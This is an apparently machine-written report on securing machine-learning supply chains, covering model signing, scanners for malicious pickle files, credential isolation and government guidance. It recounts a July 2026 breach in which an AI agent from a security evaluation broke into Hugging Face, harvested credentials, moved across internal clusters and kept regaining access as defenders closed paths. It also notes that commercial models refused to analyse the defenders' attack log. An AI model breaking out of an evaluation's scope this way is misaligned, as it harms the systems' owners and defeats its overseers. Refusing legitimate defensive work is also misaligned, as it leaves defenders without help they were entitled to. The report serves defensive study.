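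Wood was more interested in models that a company trains itself. In his example, a new version of a model appears with no matching entry in the experiment log. Its changed hash looks normal by itself, since every retraining changes the hash, but the missing entry is a warning sign. It could have exposed his own change to a model's answer about Australia's capital, unless he could also write a false entry there. Companies should therefore keep experiment logs where a training job cannot edit them.

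Wood argued that European privacy law has already given many companies "the bones" of such a record, but he offered no evidence that they have what they ought to have. He also did not examine whether the law always requires a company to retrain a model when a customer asks it to remove their data. Even a company with perfect privacy records would know only about its own customers' data, not what a stranger put into the base model it downloaded.

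### Malicious signers and stolen accounts

All of these defenses have difficulty with a malicious author who openly publishes a malicious model and signs it correctly, and with an attacker who takes over an honest publisher's account.

| Defense | Malicious author | Stolen account |
|---|---|---|
| Verified badge | Shows only which email domain the author controls | Still appears, and misleads users |
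| Hash pinning | Preserves the malicious file | Protects users who pinned a clean version |
| Model signing | Signature is valid | Depends on whether the thief can also sign |
| AI bill of materials | Author can write a false one | May reveal a version with no training record |

A malicious model can carry a valid signature even when the cryptography works, because CoSAI promises only that users get the model the producer intended to release. Signing helps if the company accepts only publishers it has chosen in advance. Open-OSS could have signed its repository, but not as OpenAI, so a company that required OpenAI's signature would have rejected it. Under such a policy, however, engineers lose access to small publishers and to any large ones that don't sign. CoSAI adds that users can stop trusting an author whom they catch in a false claim, but this does little to stop someone who can open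 another account the next day.

Whether signing protects against a stolen hub account depends on how the publisher signs. If the signing identity is separate from the hub account, the thief can upload a model but cannot sign it. Kaggle's prototype offers less protection. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the hub automatically signs each upload with the uploader's hub identity. Publishers don't have to change how they work, but a thief who logs in to a publisher's account also gets a valid signature.

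The same design weakens CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model. The claim holds when publishers prove their identity to somebody other than the hub. If the hub verifies their identity, an intruder with enough control over it could sign as any publisher. Sigstore's public log would still record the false signature, but the real publisher could find it only by checking the log for signatures they never made.

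## Scanning models and limiting what they can reach

Wood and Walker recommended inspecting models before use and running them where malicious code could do little damage. A company can do both even when it wants a model from a stranger, in which case pinning and signing don't help.

### Two kinds of scanner

A static scanner reads a model file without running it and looks for code that a genuine model wouldn't need. A dynamic scanner loads the model in a sandbox and records what it does. Static scanning is usually quicker and never runs the code, but it can only predict the code's behavior from the file.

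Bhakti, the tool from Walker's team, checks models without running them. Dropbox built it during a search of Hugging Face for malicious models in 2023 and 2024. Its broadest rule flags any Keras model that contains a Lambda layer. Two narrower rules flag layers that use a library for contacting websites or starting other programs. A script also tries to extract the layer's code for an analyst to read.

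The broad rule doesn't distinguish a malicious layer from one that just squares its inputs, so a person has to decide whether a layer is malicious. Bhakti also covers only Keras models, so it wouldn't examine a malicious pickle file.

Pickle files are harder to judge because harmless ones import functions too. Most pickle scanners compare the imports with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. These scanners miss some malicious files and flag many harmless ones.

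### What Hugging Face scans

Hugging Face runs more scanners now than it did when Wood uploaded his test models. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, an antivirus program checks every file each time someone changes a repository. For pickle files, the hub also lists the imports and highlights suspicious ones. The security vendors JFrog and Protect AI supply specialised model scanners. VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus products, added its results in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025).

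The hub warns visitors about unsafe files but does not block them, and Hugging Face advises the owners to remove them. Staff do disable repositories that they know to be malicious, as they did with the GGUF models of November 2026. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* admits that the company's check is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* lists automatic blocking as a feature for customers of its own scanner, Guardian.

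The labels are unreliable. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it uploaded a malicious file to a test repository and the hub's scanners missed it. Trail of Bits makes a competing scanner, but JFrog, a supplier to the hub, also states in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that some malicious models carry no mark. It adds that some models marked dangerous are harmless.

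In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how the labels work in practice. They looked at 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of them.

| Hugging Face's result | Pickle files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result | 685 |

The researchers examined all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found no malicious behaviour. Most were YOLO models, which restricted loaders also often refuse. The most popular one was in a repository with about 600,000 downloads a month, so the label evidently had not deterred everyone. A third of the files with a scan result were labelled "caution", and an engineer who sees that label so often will probably stop reading it.

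The "unsafe" labels in this sample were all wrong. The sample contains only popular repositories, which companies are most likely to use and where malware should be rarest, so the result may not hold for the rest of the hub.

### Measured accuracy

Qin and colleagues built their own static scanner, DITTO, to judge an import by what the file does with it. The machine learning library's normal loader opens the file, and DITTO intercepts the pickle instructions before they run. It traces each import and function call without running the risky ones, discards the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which classifies the file as either rebuilding a model or doing something else.

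YOLO models show why this helps. They use Python's `getattr` function, which fetches a named part of an object, to find one of their own components. Malware can use the same function, and a scanner that checks only the function's name can't distinguish the two uses.

The researchers compared DITTO with three existing scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. The error rates below leave out files that a scanner could not process.

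| Scanner | Files processed | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

Four seconds is a short wait for a file that an engineer may use for months. The perfect detection rate, however, depends on the language model. When the researchers substituted GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those were demonstrations that did no real harm, such as printing a message, but they did run commands. With a small Gemini model, DITTO made no mistakes. A company that used DITTO would have to retest it after every change of language model.

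The same people also designed the scanner and assembled the test, which included two attacks of their own. Models in such tests can also be mislabeled. Qin and colleagues found that one model in PickleBall's malicious collection was harmless.

Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) took the other approach in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*. Their scanner, DynaHug, loads a model in a container and counts its system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting another program. A classifier learns the usual pattern of calls from popular models that do the same task, like generating text, and flags any model that departs from it, so DynaHug doesn't need a list of dangerous functions.

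The evaluation used more than 25,000 models. Among text-generation models, DynaHug raised one false alarm on 2,025 benign models and caught 2,011 of 2,025 malicious ones. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 1,067.

That comparison makes the older scanners look worse than they probably are. The researchers created 2,000 of the malicious models by inserting 84 pieces of malicious code into harmless models, so the test has much less variety than its size suggests. PickleScan missed 958 malicious models, 956 of them from one group of 1,000 synthetic models. It caught 23 of the 25 real ones. DynaHug caught all 25, but across the study's three tasks it caught 42 of 46 real malicious models (91%). Its false-alarm rate across those tasks was about 0.8% (47 in 6,046).

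PickleScan raised no false alarms in this study but flagged 28.7% of benign files in the other. The choice of benign models probably explains most of the difference. Nambiar and colleagues tested it on popular text-generation models, all stored in PyTorch's usual weights file. Qin and colleagues used models for many tasks, including the 21 that the hub had wrongly labelled unsafe and hundreds for which it had no valid result. A company's false-alarm rate will depend on which models its engineers choose.

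Both new scanners look for malicious code that runs during loading. Neither would catch a harmful chat template or an altered weight.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious models are rare enough. Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026. Nobody knows how many are malicious, but if 1,000 were, a scanner that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 900 malicious repositories and about 32,700 harmless ones.

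- True alarms: 90% of 1,000 = 900.
- False alarms: 1% of 3,272,389 ≈ 32,700.
- Share of alarms that are real: 900 ÷ (900 + 32,700) ≈ 2.7%.

If the scanner caught every malicious repository and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the others, as DITTO did in its test, the share of alarms that are real would rise to about 4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the original scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 3,600 harmless repositories.

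This is a good reason for a hub to label files instead of blocking them, since automatic blocking would remove tens of thousands of harmless repositories to stop 900 malicious ones. It also means someone has to check the alerts, which a hub's visitors are poorly equipped to do.

A company has an easier job because it scans only the models it wants. If it considers 500 a year, a 1% false-alarm rate means about five wasted investigations. Most of its alarms may still be false, but a person can review each one while the company blocks the model. At PickleScan's 28.7% rate, it would face more than 140 false alarms a year, and reviewers would soon start approving models without checking them properly.

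### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Scanners will eventually miss malicious code, and the damage then depends on what that code can reach. Hugging Face learned this in July 2026, when an AI agent system from an OpenAI security evaluation broke in through the hub's dataset processing.

Hugging Face described four stages:

1. A malicious dataset exploited flaws in the processing software and ran code on a worker, a process that handles such jobs automatically.
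2. The intruder gained control of the machine on which the worker ran.
3. From there it collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and clusters, the groups of machines that run its software.
4. It used the credentials to move into several internal clusters over a weekend.

After the first stage, which relied on how the software handled datasets, the attack depended on the environment the worker ran in. A worker that prepares strangers' data has no obvious need for credentials for other clusters, and without them the intruder might have been confined to one machine.

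*How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the intruder spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems and regained access whenever defenders closed a path. The intruder reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found that its published software packages were clean.

The breach supports Wood and Walker's fourth premise, that ML pipelines have wide access to sensitive systems, and this time the account comes from the victim. It also shows a gap in their advice, which is almost entirely about models. A company could ban pickle, scan every model and accept only signed ones, and still load a dataset that runs code.

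### Isolation and pipeline controls

**Credentials.** A standing credential is a password or key that stays valid between uses. Wood expected to find plenty of them in ML environments. In his August 2023 post on 5stars217, he described shared notebooks that contained passwords and in-house tools with access to data and model stores. It is safer to give each job its own credential, which opens only the data the job needs and expires when the job ends. An intruder can still misuse that credential, but only briefly and only to reach that data. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials and minimal permissions, and concludes that stolen service credentials "did the heavy lifting" in the July breach.

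A training job seldom needs the open internet once it has its model and data. If the network allows connections only to a few named internal systems, malicious code has trouble downloading more tools or sending data out. SANS cautions that blocking web traffic leaves other channels open, including the lookups that translate website names into addresses, so a company has to check those too. Engineers who are used to installing packages whenever they need them will need an internal copy of the packages they use, and somebody has to keep it current.

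A training job has to save its result, but it doesn't need permission to overwrite models already in use. It can save to a holding area, and a separate system can move the new model into the main model store after checking it against the experiment log. With this setup, Wood would have had to submit his altered model, which named Sydney as Australia's capital, as a new version and get it past the check. The extra step delays each release a little, and more if a person has to approve it.

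With an internal registry, engineers download models from a company-run store, and only that store fetches from public hubs. The company can then scan models, pin hashes and check signatures in one place. A registry that keeps its own copies also protects against someone taking over an abandoned name on a hub, because changes there don't reach the company until someone approves them. In 2023, Wood criticised registry products, including JFrog's, for not screening models. JFrog now documents a two-stage scan that finds models that run code while loading, then checks whether that code is malicious. Wood's complaint no longer seems to apply to JFrog, though the evidence is the vendor's own account.

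**Logs.** The monitoring at Wood's target worked, but the investigator mistook his program for training. More alerts of the same kind would not have helped. The investigator needed to know what that job was supposed to do, including who had started it, which model it loaded, and which systems it normally contacted. Network restrictions make unexpected behavior easier to recognize. If training jobs may contact only three internal systems, for example, a connection to an unknown address is plainly wrong.

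Companies may not need special monitoring products. Elastic, which sells security software, matched the stages of the July breach to detection rules it already had for ordinary systems. But Elastic worked backwards from a known attack, which is much easier than spotting a new one.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a language model that sorts through security alerts and connects related ones. It then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which it estimates took hours instead of days. The first models it tried, from commercial providers, refused the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and now advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. It has also changed its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a staff member within minutes on any day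 of the week.

### Government and industry guidance

Wood called attacks through models "underdocumented" in 2023, but governments have since addressed the subject. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published guidance on AI and machine learning supply chains in October 2025. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* lists the partners, which include the US National Security Agency, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and agencies from Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Singapore.

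Much of the agencies' guidance fits Wood and Walker's advice. According to TechInformed, the agencies want organisations to work out how an attacker might get in, map their vulnerabilities and keep an incident response plan for the AI supply chain. Wood and Walker gave similar advice about incident response at Black Hat Asia. The agencies also refer readers to CycloneDX's format for AI bills of materials and to work on machine learning security by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice. They link their guidance to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that has a category for supply chain compromise and gives red teams and defenders shared names for attacks.

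NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), New Zealand's edition, mainly adds breadth by listing five things that an organisation may obtain from others: data, models, software, infrastructure and third-party services. Data comes first, and the July breach four months later began with a dataset.

The agencies leave each organisation to set priorities according to its own risks. A sensible approach is to start with the controls that disrupt engineers least. A platform team can set up short-lived credentials and separate write permissions once, and most engineers will hardly notice. Engineers are most likely to resist an internal registry or a ban on pickle, because these affect them every time they want to try a new model.

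Wood expected this, and was confident that his attacks would keep working because ML engineers would "fight for exceptions". The engineers would often have good reason to, since PyTorch's restricted loader rejects many harmless models, and an engineer's project may depend on one of them.

A company can grant the exception on the condition that the engineer loads the blocked model only on an isolated machine with no credentials, no company data and no route to the internet. If the model proves useful and a standard library contains its architecture, the engineer can save the weights as safetensors on that machine and bring only that file into the pipeline. The conversion removes the loading code, but it would preserve any poisoned weights.
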